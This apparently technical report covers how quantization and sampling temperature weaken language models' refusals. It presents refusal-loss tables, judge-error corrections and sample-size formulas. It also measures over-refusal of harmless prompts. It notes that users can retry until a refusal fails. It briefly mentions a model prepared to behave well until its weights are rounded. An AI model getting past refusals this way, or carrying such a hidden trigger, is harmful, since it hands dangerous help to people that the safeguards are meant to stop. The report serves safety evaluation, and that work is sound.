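At full precision, 101 of the 562 replies were harmful (18.0%), which leaves 461 that could become harmful. Rounding turned 68 replies harmful and 33 harmless, a net increase of 35. Therefore

conditional flip rate = 68 / 461 = 14.8%

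extra risk = (68 − 33) / 461 = 7.6%

The flip rate equals the extra risk plus the number of replies that became harmless divided by the number that were harmless to begin with (here 33 / 461, or 7.2%). The two measures therefore agree only if no reply becomes harmless. Toxicologists usually have to assume that no such improvements occur, but a tester with paired prompts can check this assumption, and in this case it is false.

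Because the flip rate ignores improvements, it can be well above zero when a change has no overall effect. Kaya's 8-bit build of the same model predicted ordinary text as well as the original. But only 8% of its replies matched the original's word for word, and the judge's label changed for 9.6% of prompts, a percentage Kaya calls churn. The net shift toward harmful replies was 0.7 points, with an interval that included zero. About 29 replies turned harmful and 25 turned harmless, so the extra risk is 4 / 461, or 0.9%, but the conditional flip rate is 29 / 461, or 6.3%. A limit set at a 5% flip rate would reject this build even though the changes look random.

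Churn can occur without a change of setting. When Kaya sampled replies at a temperature of 0.7, two runs of the same full-precision Qwen2.5-3B weights disagreed on 15.1% of prompts, so the flip rate at that temperature is above zero even at a dose of zero.

The same problem affects some of the headline results in *Alignment Collapse*, which describes Mistral-7B as losing 15.2% of its refusals when its KV cache is rounded to 4 bits. That figure is the flip rate, the share of the original refusals that became compliant (50 of 328). Another 44 replies changed from compliance to refusal, so the net loss was 6 refusals, or 1.8% of the original 328, and the refusal rate on AdvBench fell only from 63.1% to 61.9%. Mixtral-8x7B had a flip rate of 10.6% and no change in its refusal rate. The difference between flip rate and net loss matters much less when a model loses most of its refusals. For Qwen-2.5-7B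 at 4 bits, the flip rate was 90.3% and the net loss was 89.9% of the original refusals.

There is still a good argument for reporting flips. If a model starts answering a question about nerve agents and stops answering one about shoplifting, the net change is zero, but most people would call the model less safe. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) found offsetting changes across 50 quantized models. Up to 21% of replies switched between biased and unbiased with no significant change in the overall score. In one family of builds, biased replies became 10.3% less common for questions about short people and 7% more common for questions about men.

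Extra risk is therefore the better response for a benchmark dose, but testers should calculate it separately for each kind of harm. If they also report flips, they need a comparison such as the 8-bit build to show how many flips occur without any net effect.

### How mistakes by the judge change the curve

All of these counts depend on the judge. A judge's sensitivity is the probability that it labels a harmful reply as harmful, and its specificity is the probability that it labels a harmless reply as harmless. The measured rate of harm is then

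measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging this equation gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since the 1970s and that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend for judge models:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge's error rates are the same at every dose, false alarms add the same constant to every measured rate, and this constant cancels when the tester subtracts one rate from another. But the measured difference is still too small, because it equals the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). The measured curve is therefore flatter than the true one and reaches the benchmark response at a higher dose, so the resulting limit is too lenient.

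Errors that change with the dose can do more damage. The numbers in this table are invented, and the measured rate at zero dose is 12.5% in every row.

| Judge's errors | True rate, zero dose → high dose | Sensitivity | Specificity | Measured rate at high dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10% → 20% | 80% | 95% | 20% |
| More false alarms at high dose | 10% → 10% | 80% | 95% → 85% | 21.5% |
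| More missed harm at high dose | 10% → 20% | 80% → 40% | 95% | 12% |

Additional false alarms raise the measured rate by 9 points when the true rate has not changed, and additional missed harm hides a doubling of the true rate. Correcting all the rates with the sensitivity and specificity measured at zero dose would fix neither error. In the row with more false alarms, the correction would change the measured 21.5% to 22%, which is further from the true 10%.

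Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of failure in real data, where a judge made different errors on biology answers from two models. Using one shared correction for both produced a confident estimate that ranked the models' accuracy in the wrong order. A tester should therefore estimate the judge's errors separately at each dose, from replies that people have labelled.

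That takes many human labels. For the judge in the first row, with 100 human-labelled harmful replies and 100 harmless ones, Lee and colleagues' formula gives an uncertainty of about ±5 percentage points on a true rate of 20%, even with unlimited test prompts. The number of human labels can therefore limit the accuracy of a benchmark dose more than computing power does.

Both kinds of error seem to occur in Kaya's data. For Qwen2.5-3B with a fixed opening, the judge labelled 21.1% of replies harmful across the two builds, while the figure from the human labels was 38.3%. When the judge labelled a reply harmful, this matched the human label about 90% of the time. These figures imply a sensitivity of only about 49% and a specificity of about 96%, so the judge would shrink a true difference to roughly 45% of its size. Dividing the judge's measured shift of 6.2 points by 0.45 gives about 14 points.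 The shift in the human labels was 19.4 points, but the interval was wide (6.0 to 33.4) and Kaya was the only labeller.

Many of the disagreements involved replies cut off by Kaya's 128-token cap, which 85% of the 4-bit model's replies reached. The judge and the human labels disagreed on 27.9% of the cut-off replies but only 12.9% of the complete ones. The judge tended to count a reply only if it contained harmful content, while Kaya also counted replies that had clearly begun to provide it. If raising the dose makes a model wordier, more replies will reach the cap and the judge will make more errors.

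Incoherent text causes a similar problem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared several safety judges with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges were less accurate when attacks distorted the text or when the replies came from an unfamiliar model. It describes the judges as only slightly better than chance, but that is too pessimistic for ordinary tests, because the human labels covered only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful. Rounding and high temperatures can also distort text, so a judge that works well on the original model may fail at the highest doses.

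The measured response also depends on how garbled replies are labelled. *Alignment Collapse* counted them as refusals in its human check. By that rule, a setting that made every reply garbled would get a perfect safety score, and a curve that had been rising would turn back down. Kaya's judge had a separate label for incoherent replies, which is a better starting point because a tester can plot their share separately and stop fitting the safety curve where that share becomes large.

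### Refusing harmless requests

A model can also avoid harmful replies by refusing nearly everything, so over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, needs its own dose-response curve. A toxicologist would likewise model liver damage and weight loss separately.

The 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B looks safer if one counts only the jailbreak prompts it fulfils, but it also refused 15.2% of harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, up from 9.5% at full precision. Its refusal rate on plainly worded harmless requests hardly changed. Kaya concludes that the model had not become better at recognizing harm. It seems to have become more likely to refuse requests worded like jailbreaks, although this comparison was exploratory.

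Benchmark doses can differ widely depending on which response is measured. *Alignment Collapse* reduced the KV cache of LLaMA-3.1-8B to 3 bits and found that the refusal rate on AdvBench rose slightly, from 93.1% to 96.3%, while false refusals on safe prompts that merely sound dangerous rose from 7.6% to 30.4%. That setting would exceed a benchmark dose based on false refusals but not one based on harmful replies. The two curves should stay separate, because in a combined score an increase in false refusals would cancel an increase in harmful replies.

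### How many prompts does a test need?

Testers usually send the same prompts at every dose, so the replies at any two doses can be paired by prompt. McNemar's test, the standard method for paired yes-or-no data, uses only the pairs whose labels differ. If rounding had no net effect, the 101 changed labels in the Qwen2.5-3B example should split about evenly between the two directions, but they split 68 to 33. The chance of a split at least that uneven, the p-value, is about 0.0006. Treating the two sets of replies as independent samples would raise it to about 0.01, because that ignores how many prompts got the same label twice.

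Pairing also reduces the number of prompts a test needs. For a test with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real shift, the formula in Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, comes to

number of prompts = 7.85 × (churn − shift²) / shift²

where 7.85 is (1.960 + 0.842)², from the normal distribution. A 5-point shift is 0.05 in this formula. The churn values in the table are close to those of Kaya's 8-bit and 4-bit builds.

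| Churn | Prompts to detect a 5-point shift | Prompts to detect a 1-point shift |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | Not possible, since a shift cannot exceed churn | 2,350 |
| 10% | 310 | 7,840 |
| 18% | 560 | 14,120 |

Detecting a rise from 18% to 23% would take about 1,020 prompts at each setting without pairing, compared with 560 paired prompts at 18% churn. Kotawala found that pairing typically cut the required sample size by a factor of 2.15 across 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard.

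Detecting a shift one-fifth as large takes about 25 times as many prompts. AdvBench has 520 prompts, which is slightly too few for a 5-point shift at 18% churn and far too few for a 1-point shift. A benchmark dose uses data from several settings, so each small shift doesn't have to be significant separately. But estimating the dose for 1% extra risk still takes thousands of prompts, and with fewer the interval will be very wide.

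The same calculation shows how large a shift Kaya's 8-bit tests could reliably detect. As *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains for a different kind of test, the smallest shift that a paired comparison can reliably detect depends on churn as well as on the number of items. It is approximately 2.8 × √(churn / number of prompts), or 3.7 points with 9.6% churn and 562 prompts. The 8-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B showed no significant shift, but the test could easily have missed a real increase of 2 or 3 points.

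Sampling several replies per prompt can help when the temperature is above zero, because averaging them removes some of the random variation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a sample-size formula that accounts for repeated replies. Repeated replies cannot replace a longer list of prompts, however, because a model's response to one request about malware is weak evidence of how it will respond to requests about poison.

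A long list of prompts can contain less information than its length suggests if many of them resemble each other. When Kotawala treated the questions in each school subject as a related group, unresolved comparisons between neighbouring models on one leaderboard rose from 4 of 9 to 6 of 9. A list with fifty versions of the same request for malware would have the same weakness. Testers should therefore resample whole groups of related prompts when they calculate the interval around a benchmark dose.

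## What happens to refusal as numerical precision falls?

Rounding causes the largest errors when one number is much larger than the others in its group. The table shows four small numbers rounded to 4 bits, first on their own and then with a fifth number, 14.60, in the same group.

| Original number | Rounded without 14.60 | Rounded with 14.60 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.40 | −0.40 | 0 |
| −0.13 | −0.15 | 0 |
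| 0.21 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 14.60 | | 15.00 |

On their own, the four numbers span 0.75. Sixteen levels have 15 steps between them, so each step is 0.05 and rounding changes no number by more than 0.02. Adding the fifth number widens the range to 15, so each step becomes 1. Rounding then changes the fifth number by less than 3% but turns all four small numbers into zero.

Language models contain many numbers like 14.60, which engineers call outliers. If a model's tendency to refuse depends on small numbers that share a grid with an outlier, rounding can erase that tendency. Engineers usually address this by splitting the numbers into smaller groups, each with its own grid, which requires storing more step sizes. Two formats with the same number of bits can therefore do very different amounts of damage.

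### Rounding the KV cache

For each token, every layer of a model stores two lists of numbers in the KV cache, a key and a value. The key determines how strongly later steps draw on that token, and the value contains the information they take from it. Each position in these lists is called a channel.

*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* left the weights at 16 bits and rounded only the cache, with a separate grid for each token. The study tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters on 1,894 prompts from five benchmarks, and its main experiments ran at temperature zero. Its judge agreed with human raters on 94% of 200 sampled replies. The table shows the percentage of AdvBench's 520 harmful requests that each model refused.

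| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.0 | 99.0 | 10.0 | 19.4 | 20.2 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 93.8 | 94.2 | 91.9 | 47.7 | 14.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 96.9 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 55.8 | 1.9 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 91.9 | 91.5 | 88.5 | 74.6 | 16.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1 | 63.3 | 61.9 | 63.5 | 17.7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 72.7 | 73.3 | 72.7 | 77.5 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.1 | 92.9 | 94.4 | 96.3 | 40.6 |
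| Gemma-2-9B | 99.0 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 98.3 | 8.1 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 98.1 | 98.1 | 98.5 | 97.3 | 49.2 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 94.8 | 95.2 | 93.8 | 94.4 | 12.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 98.8 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 98.1 | 1.5 |

Refusal doesn't change in any of the eleven models at 8 bits. Seven of them still refuse about as often at 3 bits as they did at their original precision, or slightly more often, but lose at least half of their refusals at 2 bits. Qwen-2.5-7B starts losing refusals at a much higher precision. In a test on 19 harmful requests that lowered precision in smaller steps, it lost 5 of its 18 original refusals at 6 bits and 15 of the 18 at 5 bits.

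Gemma-2-9B has the steepest curve. The share of its original refusals that turned into compliance rose from 0.8% at 3 bits to 91.8% at 2 bits. Part of that steepness comes from measuring the dose in bits. On the relative-step scale, d, the drop from 3 to 2 bits adds more to the dose than all the earlier reductions combined.

Larger models keep refusing at lower precision, but their refusal rates eventually collapse too. At 3 bits, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model kept nearly all its AdvBench refusals, while the 7-billion-parameter version had lost most of its own. At 2 bits, the larger model refused only 1.5% of requests. On HarmBench, a second list of harmful requests, its decline was already visible at 3 bits, where its refusal rate fell from 66.9% to 61.2%.

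### Would an operator notice?

*Alignment Collapse* calls the loss of refusal silent because perplexity, the usual check on a compressed model, can miss it. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. The study's main example, Mistral-7B at 4 bits, is weak evidence of a hidden loss of safety. Its perplexity was only 1.03 times the original, but flips towards refusal almost entirely offset the 15.2% flip rate.

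Qwen-2.5-7B lost far more refusals, but other measures also showed the damage. Its perplexity rose from 6.5 to 1,803 at 6 bits and to about 45,000 at 4 bits. At 6 bits, it passed only 16.8% of a set of formatting tests, down from 69.5%. At 4 bits, it refused 97.2% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a benchmark of harmless questions that sound dangerous, but only 10% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. The model no longer distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, and it would fail almost any quality check.

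Yi-1.5-9B at 3 bits is a better example of a hidden loss. Its refusal rate fell by 17 points while its perplexity rose by only about a quarter, from 5.3 to 6.7. In every other case in the table where refusal fell by more than 10 points, perplexity rose about fivefold or more. Llama-3.1-8B at 3 bits had nearly five times its original perplexity but refused slightly more often. Perplexity therefore reveals most of the collapses in this study, but an operator can't infer the refusal rate from it.

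vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, offers two 8-bit floating-point formats that also weakened Qwen-2.5-7B's refusals. On 100 AdvBench requests, refusal fell from 99% to 93% in one format (e4m3) and to 69% in the other (e5m2). Floating-point formats use some of their bits to record a number's rough size, which leaves fewer for its exact value. A number can be off by up to about 6% in e4m3 and 11% in e5m2, so larger numbers can have larger errors. The study tested these formats only on its most fragile model, and most models might tolerate them.

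The performance figures from speculative decoding do not reliably reveal a loss of refusal. The researchers paired Qwen-2.5-7B with a small draft model and rounded only the main model's cache. At 4 bits, refusal on AdvBench fell from 87.5% to zero, the main model accepted 23.5% of the draft's tokens instead of 38.8%, and speed fell by a third. At 3 bits, refusal was also zero, but acceptance rose above its original level to 43.4% and speed was almost normal. The paper says these figures gave no warning, which is fair for 3 bits but too strong for 4 bits.

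### How rounding damages refusal

Earlier research on the inner workings of models found that refusal depends on a few directions in a model's internal activity. In the simplest version of this idea, the model computes a score along one such direction and refuses if the score exceeds a cut-off. The margin, m, is how far the score lies above the cut-off. If rounding adds random noise with standard deviation σ to the score, then

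probability that a refusal flips = Φ(−m/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The noise grows roughly in proportion to the rounding step, so if σ is 1 at 4 bits, it is about 2.1 at 3 bits and 5 at 2 bits. A refusal with a margin of 5 would then flip with a probability of 0.00003% at 4 bits, 1% at 3 bits and 16% at 2 bits. Harm can therefore seem to appear suddenly even though the underlying curve is smooth and never quite reaches zero.

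This simple model can't explain the worst results. Its flip probability stays below 50% however large the noise gets, because random noise raises the score as often as it lowers it. At 2 bits, though, ten of the eleven language models flipped more than half of their refusals. Either the rounding errors consistently push towards compliance, or they disrupt the language model so badly that a single score no longer describes what it does. A consistent push is plausible because in Kaya's comparison builds, the pattern of the errors determined the direction of the shift.

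*Alignment Collapse* also states that refusal is 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable to rounding than text prediction in general. That figure assumes that the refusal directions carry only 0.1% to 1% of the average signal strength per direction, which the study did not measure.

The paper measured where the damage occurs by rounding one layer at a time to 3 bits, with a single grid for the whole layer. Rounding the first layer of Qwen-2.5-7B flipped 68.8% of its refusals, while rounding any single layer of Gemma-2-9B flipped at most 5.4%. Rounding keys does much more damage than rounding values. In eight of nine models, rounding the keys alone caused at least 76% of the damage.

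The researchers then tested whether outliers were to blame. They took each model's most sensitive layer, gave every channel its own grid, and calculated the per-channel reduction (PCR):

PCR = 1 − (flip rate with a grid for each channel) / (flip rate with one grid for the layer)

A PCR near 100% means that refusal depends on small channels that an outlier had erased and that separate grids restore. A PCR near zero means that separate grids don't help, as one would expect if refusal depends on the outlier channels themselves. A similar formula applies to the rounding error:

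PCR for squared error = 1 − (average of Rc²) / R²

Here Rc is the range of a channel that matters for refusal, and R is the largest range of any channel in the layer. Separate grids remove 99% of the squared error if the refusal channels have a tenth of the largest range, but only 19% if they have nine-tenths of it.

The best evidence for this account comes from two repairs that worked on different models. One kept the first two layers of the cache at 16 bits, and the other gave each group of 64 channels its own quantization grid.

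| Model | Flip rate with no repair | First two layers at 16 bits | Groups of 64 channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B at 4 bits | 90.3% | 1.9% | 88.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B at 2 bits | 92.0% | 79.2% | 2.7% |

Separate grids worked for Gemma-2-9B, as the account predicts for a model with a PCR of 100%. Qwen-2.5-7B had a PCR of 54.5%, and most of its damage came from one layer, which the first repair protects. The method also identified the right repair for OLMo-2-7B, which was not used to develop it.

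PCR is less reliable between these extremes. Yi-1.5-9B had a slightly lower PCR than Qwen-2.5-7B, but its damage was spread over 33 of its 48 layers, so the recommended fix was separate grids for Yi and protected layers for Qwen. DeepSeek-7B had a PCR of 87.5%, but a method that gives each key channel its own grid removed only 22% of its flips at 2 bits. None of the eleven models had a PCR below 30%, so nobody has tested the diagnostic on a model whose refusal depends almost entirely on outliers.

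### Rounding the weights

People who run models on their own computers usually round the weights, and the rounding method matters even more for these models. Kadadekar's audit tested six models of up to about 7 billion parameters in 51 combinations of model and format. Most were in GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary hardware, at seven levels of precision from 16 bits down to about 2. Eleven others were 4-bit versions made with AWQ or GPTQ, a similar method.

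The audit uses "hidden danger" to mean that a version refuses at least 10 points less often while its quality score falls by no more than 2 points. Nine versions met this definition, and their refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 points. In the table, the digit in a GGUF format's name is its approximate number of bits, and the last column shows the largest change in refusal, in either direction, based on the main judge's labels.

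| Format | Versions tested | Hidden danger | Rejected by the audit | Largest change in refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 3 | 16.4 |
| AWQ (4-bit) | 5 | 3 | 4 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ (4-bit) | 6 | 4 | 5 | 51.4 |

Within GGUF, the largest change in refusal grows as the number of bits falls, as expected of a dose-response relationship. But AWQ and GPTQ do far more damage at 4 bits than GGUF does at 2, so ranking these formats by bits alone would put them in the wrong order.

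The largest losses are less certain for two reasons. First, the smallest Llama model gained 8 points in quality, which is odd because rounding adds no knowledge, and its AWQ and GPTQ versions may have changed the length or style of their replies. Second, the results depend on the measure. The 68-point loss comes from the audit's direct refusal measure, but no version changed by more than 56.8 points on the judge's labels. Similarly, the one hidden danger in Q3_K_S lost 13.6 points on the direct measure, but no Q3_K_S version changed by more than 8.2 points on the judge's labels. Still, using a second judge did not change the classification of any of the nine.

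In the AWQ and GPTQ versions, Kadadekar also found that neurons responding differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this was no worse in the dangerous versions. The refusal direction barely changed, with a cosine similarity to the original above 0.97 in every rounded version (1 means identical). Rounding therefore doesn't seem to destroy the direction, but it could still shift the score along it, which this measurement would not detect.

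### Separating rounding from retraining

*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has the smoothest curves. It tested four ways of compressing Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct. The table shows the Llama model's attack success rate, which was 0.3% before compression.

| Precision | AWQ | AQLM | LLM-QAT | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 10.5% | 17.1% | 15.1% | 41.7% |
| 4 bits | 17.4% | 18.5% | 16.9% | 42.3% |
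| 3 bits | 29.5% | 28.6% | 25.4% | 67.3% |
| 2 bits | 38.6% | 40.1% | 36.9% | 82.0% |

Harm rises with each reduction in precision, so any standard benchmark-dose curve could describe these results. However, AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA also retrain the model on sample text, and even harmless training text can weaken refusal. With QLoRA, attack success jumps from 0.3% to 41.7% at 8 bits and then barely changes at 4 bits. If rounding were the main cause, the larger jump should come between 8 and 4 bits. A 16-bit model with the same retraining would be a fair control.

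The sample text can affect refusal more than the precision does. When Chen and colleagues used ten harmful examples instead of harmless ones, the 4-bit QLoRA model fulfilled 85.3% of harmful requests. An attacker can also prepare a model that behaves well until someone rounds its weights.

AWQ does no retraining, so its column is better evidence about the effect of rounding. The paper's main results give a much higher figure for 4-bit AWQ, 42.4%, but that comes from a test with altered sampling. The original model already fulfilled 25.1% of requests in that test, so the increase was about 17 percentage points.

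Chen and colleagues also propose repairing the compressed model by training it to prefer the original model's replies, changing only the weights that matter most for safety. This reduced attack success to 1.8% at 4 bits and 12.4% at 2 bits. Much of the damage is therefore reversible without adding bits, so a limit on bit-width alone would wrongly exclude some repaired models.

### Why the audits disagree

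In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) found much smaller effects. They compressed two models with four methods and asked them 1,067 questions chosen to be difficult for modern models. The table shows the percentage of replies that a judge model labelled safe.

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
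| Original, 16 bits | 93.1 | 84.8 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 89.5 | 83.1 |
| QUIK, 4 bits | 93.3 | 76.4 |
| QuIP#, 4 bits | 84.4 | 79.5 |
| AQLM, 2 bits | 89.0 | 77.9 |
| QuIP#, 2 bits | 84.3 | 70.1 |

No safety ranking of quantization methods or bit-widths holds for both Llama and Mistral. QUIK is the safest 4-bit method for Llama but the least safe for Mistral. For Llama, AQLM at 2 bits is safer than QuIP# at 4 bits, and QuIP# reduces safety by about the same amount at 2 bits as at 4.

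Five linguists also rated replies from some of the Llama versions. They judged 7.4% of the original model's replies unsafe, compared with 7.8% for QUIK at 4 bits and 13.5% for QuIP# at 2 bits. The increase for QuIP# is an extra risk of about 6.6%, less than the 10% that toxicologists usually choose as the benchmark response. When the model's refusal direction was deliberately removed, 37.0% of its replies were unsafe.

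Differences between audits can reverse the measured effect of lower precision, even for the same model. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) found that Qwen3-1.7B fulfilled 56.7% of harmful requests at 16 bits and 77.6% at 4 bits. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) found that the same model's rate of harmful replies fell slightly at 4 bits, from 20.4% to 18.8%.

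Several differences in method could explain this. Prosvirnin and colleagues used NF4, a 4-bit format with levels closer together near zero, where most weights lie, while Agnihotri and colleagues used 4-bit integers. The two studies also used different requests and judged replies differently, one by whether they fulfilled the request and the other by how harmful their content was. Judging harmfulness matters a great deal here because 42% of the 4-bit replies in *Jagged Robustness* were incoherent, up from 3% at 16 bits. One printed reply only repeats itself. Such a reply doesn't refuse, but it doesn't help anyone do harm either, so some of the 21-point rise probably doesn't reflect greater danger.

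Judges also give different results for intact models. For the 16-bit Qwen3-4B, Agnihotri and colleagues report a fulfilment rate of 14.7% with one judge and 35.9% with another, although the prompts also differed somewhat. In Kadadekar's audit, the refusal rates from keyword rules and the main judge differed by as much as 65 percentage points for one model. Differences this large can hide a real dose-response curve or create a false one if the judge's errors change with the dose.

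The difficulty of the requests also matters. With a 4-bit KV cache, DeepSeek-7B flipped 3.7% of its refusals on AdvBench but 13.3% on HarmBench. It had originally refused only about half of the HarmBench requests, so many of those refusals probably had narrow margins. A study that uses only blatant requests will tend to find that harm begins at a lower precision. Headline figures also differ in what they measure, since some are counts of flips in one direction and others are net changes.

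Several newer models refuse harmful requests about as often at 4 bits as at 16. In *Silent Alarm*, Qwen3-8B refused 75.4% of harmful requests at 16 bits, 76.0% at 8 bits and 78.9% at 4 bits. Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-9B also changed very little. However, these tests stopped at 4 bits, and most models in *Alignment Collapse* also looked safe at 4 bits but failed at 2. The two studies also rounded different parts of the model, so a safe result for weights doesn't imply a safe result for the cache.

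### The shape of the curve

For some models, refusal rises before it collapses. The table shows the percentages of harmful HarmBench requests and safe XSTest prompts that two models from *Alignment Collapse* refused at different cache precisions.

| | 16 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmful requests | 65.3 | 65.0 | 76.6 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safe prompts | 7.6 | 7.2 | 30.4 | 85.2 |
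| Mistral-Small-24B, harmful requests | 63.4 | 67.8 | 78.1 | 50.0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, safe prompts | 12.0 | 13.6 | 22.4 | 82.4 |

At 3 bits, both models refuse more prompts, safe and harmful alike. At 2 bits, they refuse most of the safe prompts but no more than half of the harmful ones. Compliance with harmful requests therefore falls and then rises, which EFSA's standard curves can't fit. Qwen-2.5-7B breaks the pattern in a different way, refusing more AdvBench requests at 2 bits than at 4.

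Even where the curve only rises, the bit-widths are badly spaced for estimating a benchmark dose. Gemma-2-9B has an extra risk of about 0.7% at 3 bits and 92% at 2 bits. The dose for 10% extra risk lies between them, but these data give almost no information about where. Designs of this kind performed worst in EPA's simulation.

Operators can create intermediate doses by rounding only some layers, but the effect on refusal still depends on the grids. Rounding the first four of Mistral-7B's 32 layers to 3 bits, with one grid per layer, flipped 81.6% of its refusals on the study's own 63 prompts. Rounding all 32 layers to 3 bits, with one grid per token, flipped about a quarter. The number of rounded layers is also not a reliable measure of dose. In Qwen-2.5-7B, keeping the first four layers at 16 bits protected refusal less well than keeping only the first two.

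## What happens as sampling temperature rises, alone and together with lower precision?

Rounding changes the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens. Temperature leaves those scores alone and changes how often the software picks a token other than the top one. If token i has the score z_i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is the temperature and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The formula has no value at T = 0, which software handles as a special case.

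### A curve that is almost flat near zero

Suppose only two tokens matter, one that opens a refusal and one that opens a compliant answer, and the refusal token leads by a gap of g. The probability of compliance is then

P(T) = 1 / (1 + exp(g / T))

With a gap of 4, it rises as follows.

| Temperature | Probability of compliance | Average number of replies per compliant one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.00016% | 617,000 |
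| 0.5 | 0.03% | 2,980 |
| 1.0 | 1.8% | 56 |
| 1.5 | 6.5% | 15 |
| 2.0 | 11.9% | 8 |

The probability of a harmful reply is above zero at every temperature above zero, so this curve has no threshold. A test with a few thousand replies would still almost certainly find no harm at a temperature of 0.3, so a NOAEL taken from the curve would mostly reflect how many replies the tester sampled.

Because the background response is zero here, extra risk equals P(T), and the benchmark dose follows directly:

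benchmark temperature = g / ln((1 − BMR) / BMR)

For a gap of 4, the benchmark temperature is 0.87 at a benchmark response of 1% and 1.82 at 10%. Halving the gap halves both temperatures. The gap varies from prompt to prompt, so the benchmark temperature for a list of prompts depends heavily on how many requests the model only just refuses.

Many programs also discard unlikely tokens. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps the smallest set of the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p set to 0.9, a gap of 4, and the temperature applied before the cut-off, only the refusal token is kept until the temperature reaches 1.82. The model cannot comply below that temperature, and the probability of compliance jumps to 10% just above it. The cut-off creates a threshold that the model itself does not have, so a benchmark temperature means little unless the tester also reports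 the cut-off.

Actual refusals depend on more than one token. A model can open with "I" and continue with "can't" or "can", so the gap of 4 is only an illustration.

### Repeated attempts

A user who doesn't like a refusal can press the button again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a p = 1.8% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 17% over ten attempts and about 60% over fifty. Keeping the risk over fifty attempts below 1% lowers the benchmark temperature for a gap of 4 from 0.87 to 0.47.

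An average attack success rate isn't enough for this calculation. Suppose two models each fulfil 5% of harmful requests. One always fulfils the same 5 requests out of 100 and refuses the other 95, so fifty attempts at each request still succeed on only those 5. The other has a 5% chance of fulfilling any request on each attempt, so fifty attempts at each would succeed at least once on about 92 of the 100.

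Real models seem to lie between these cases. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) took prompts that seven models refused at temperature zero and drew ten replies to each at higher temperatures. At a temperature of 2.0, the models still gave a coherent refusal 91.9% of the time on average. Depending on the model, 14.5% to 38.2% of the prompts produced at least one coherent answer in ten tries. If every prompt had the same 8.1% chance of losing its refusal on each try, about 57% would lose it at least once. Failures therefore seem to cluster in certain prompts, although the 8.1% includes garbled replies and the 14.5% to 38.2% range does not. About half of the prompts on the full list were harmless, so some of the lost refusals were improvements.

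Some testers already sample several replies per prompt. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of refusals to dangerous biology requests, ran each of its 542 prompts ten times on 52 models. It reports the average, which is the right figure for a single request but a poor measure of the risk from a user who keeps trying.

Howard and colleagues also propose a way to keep the high temperature while preserving more refusals. The software first generates at temperature zero and checks the opening words. If they match a known refusal, it finishes that reply and returns it. If they don't, it discards them and samples at the high temperature. This raised the preserved share of refusals from 91.9% to 98.3% and made other replies 2.2% to 4.3% slower at the median. A rule that limited only temperature would forbid this setup, even though the setup prevents most of the lost refusals.

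Some developers no longer let users set the temperature. According to OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature the user sends, and Claude Sonnet 5 has the same restriction. Temperature is therefore a deployment setting mainly for models that people run themselves and for services that still accept it.

### Why the average can stay still

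Raising the temperature can make either refusal or compliance more likely. For example, refusal might lead by 1 on one prompt and compliance by 1 on another.

| | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance when refusal leads by 1 | 0% | 11.9% | 26.9% | 33.9% |
| Compliance when compliance leads by 1 | 100% | 88.1% | 73.1% | 66.1% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that two runs disagree on a prompt | 0% | 21% | 39% | 45% |

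The average attack success rate is the same at every temperature, but individual decisions become close to coin flips as temperature rises. A dose-response curve for the average would therefore be flat and have no benchmark dose.

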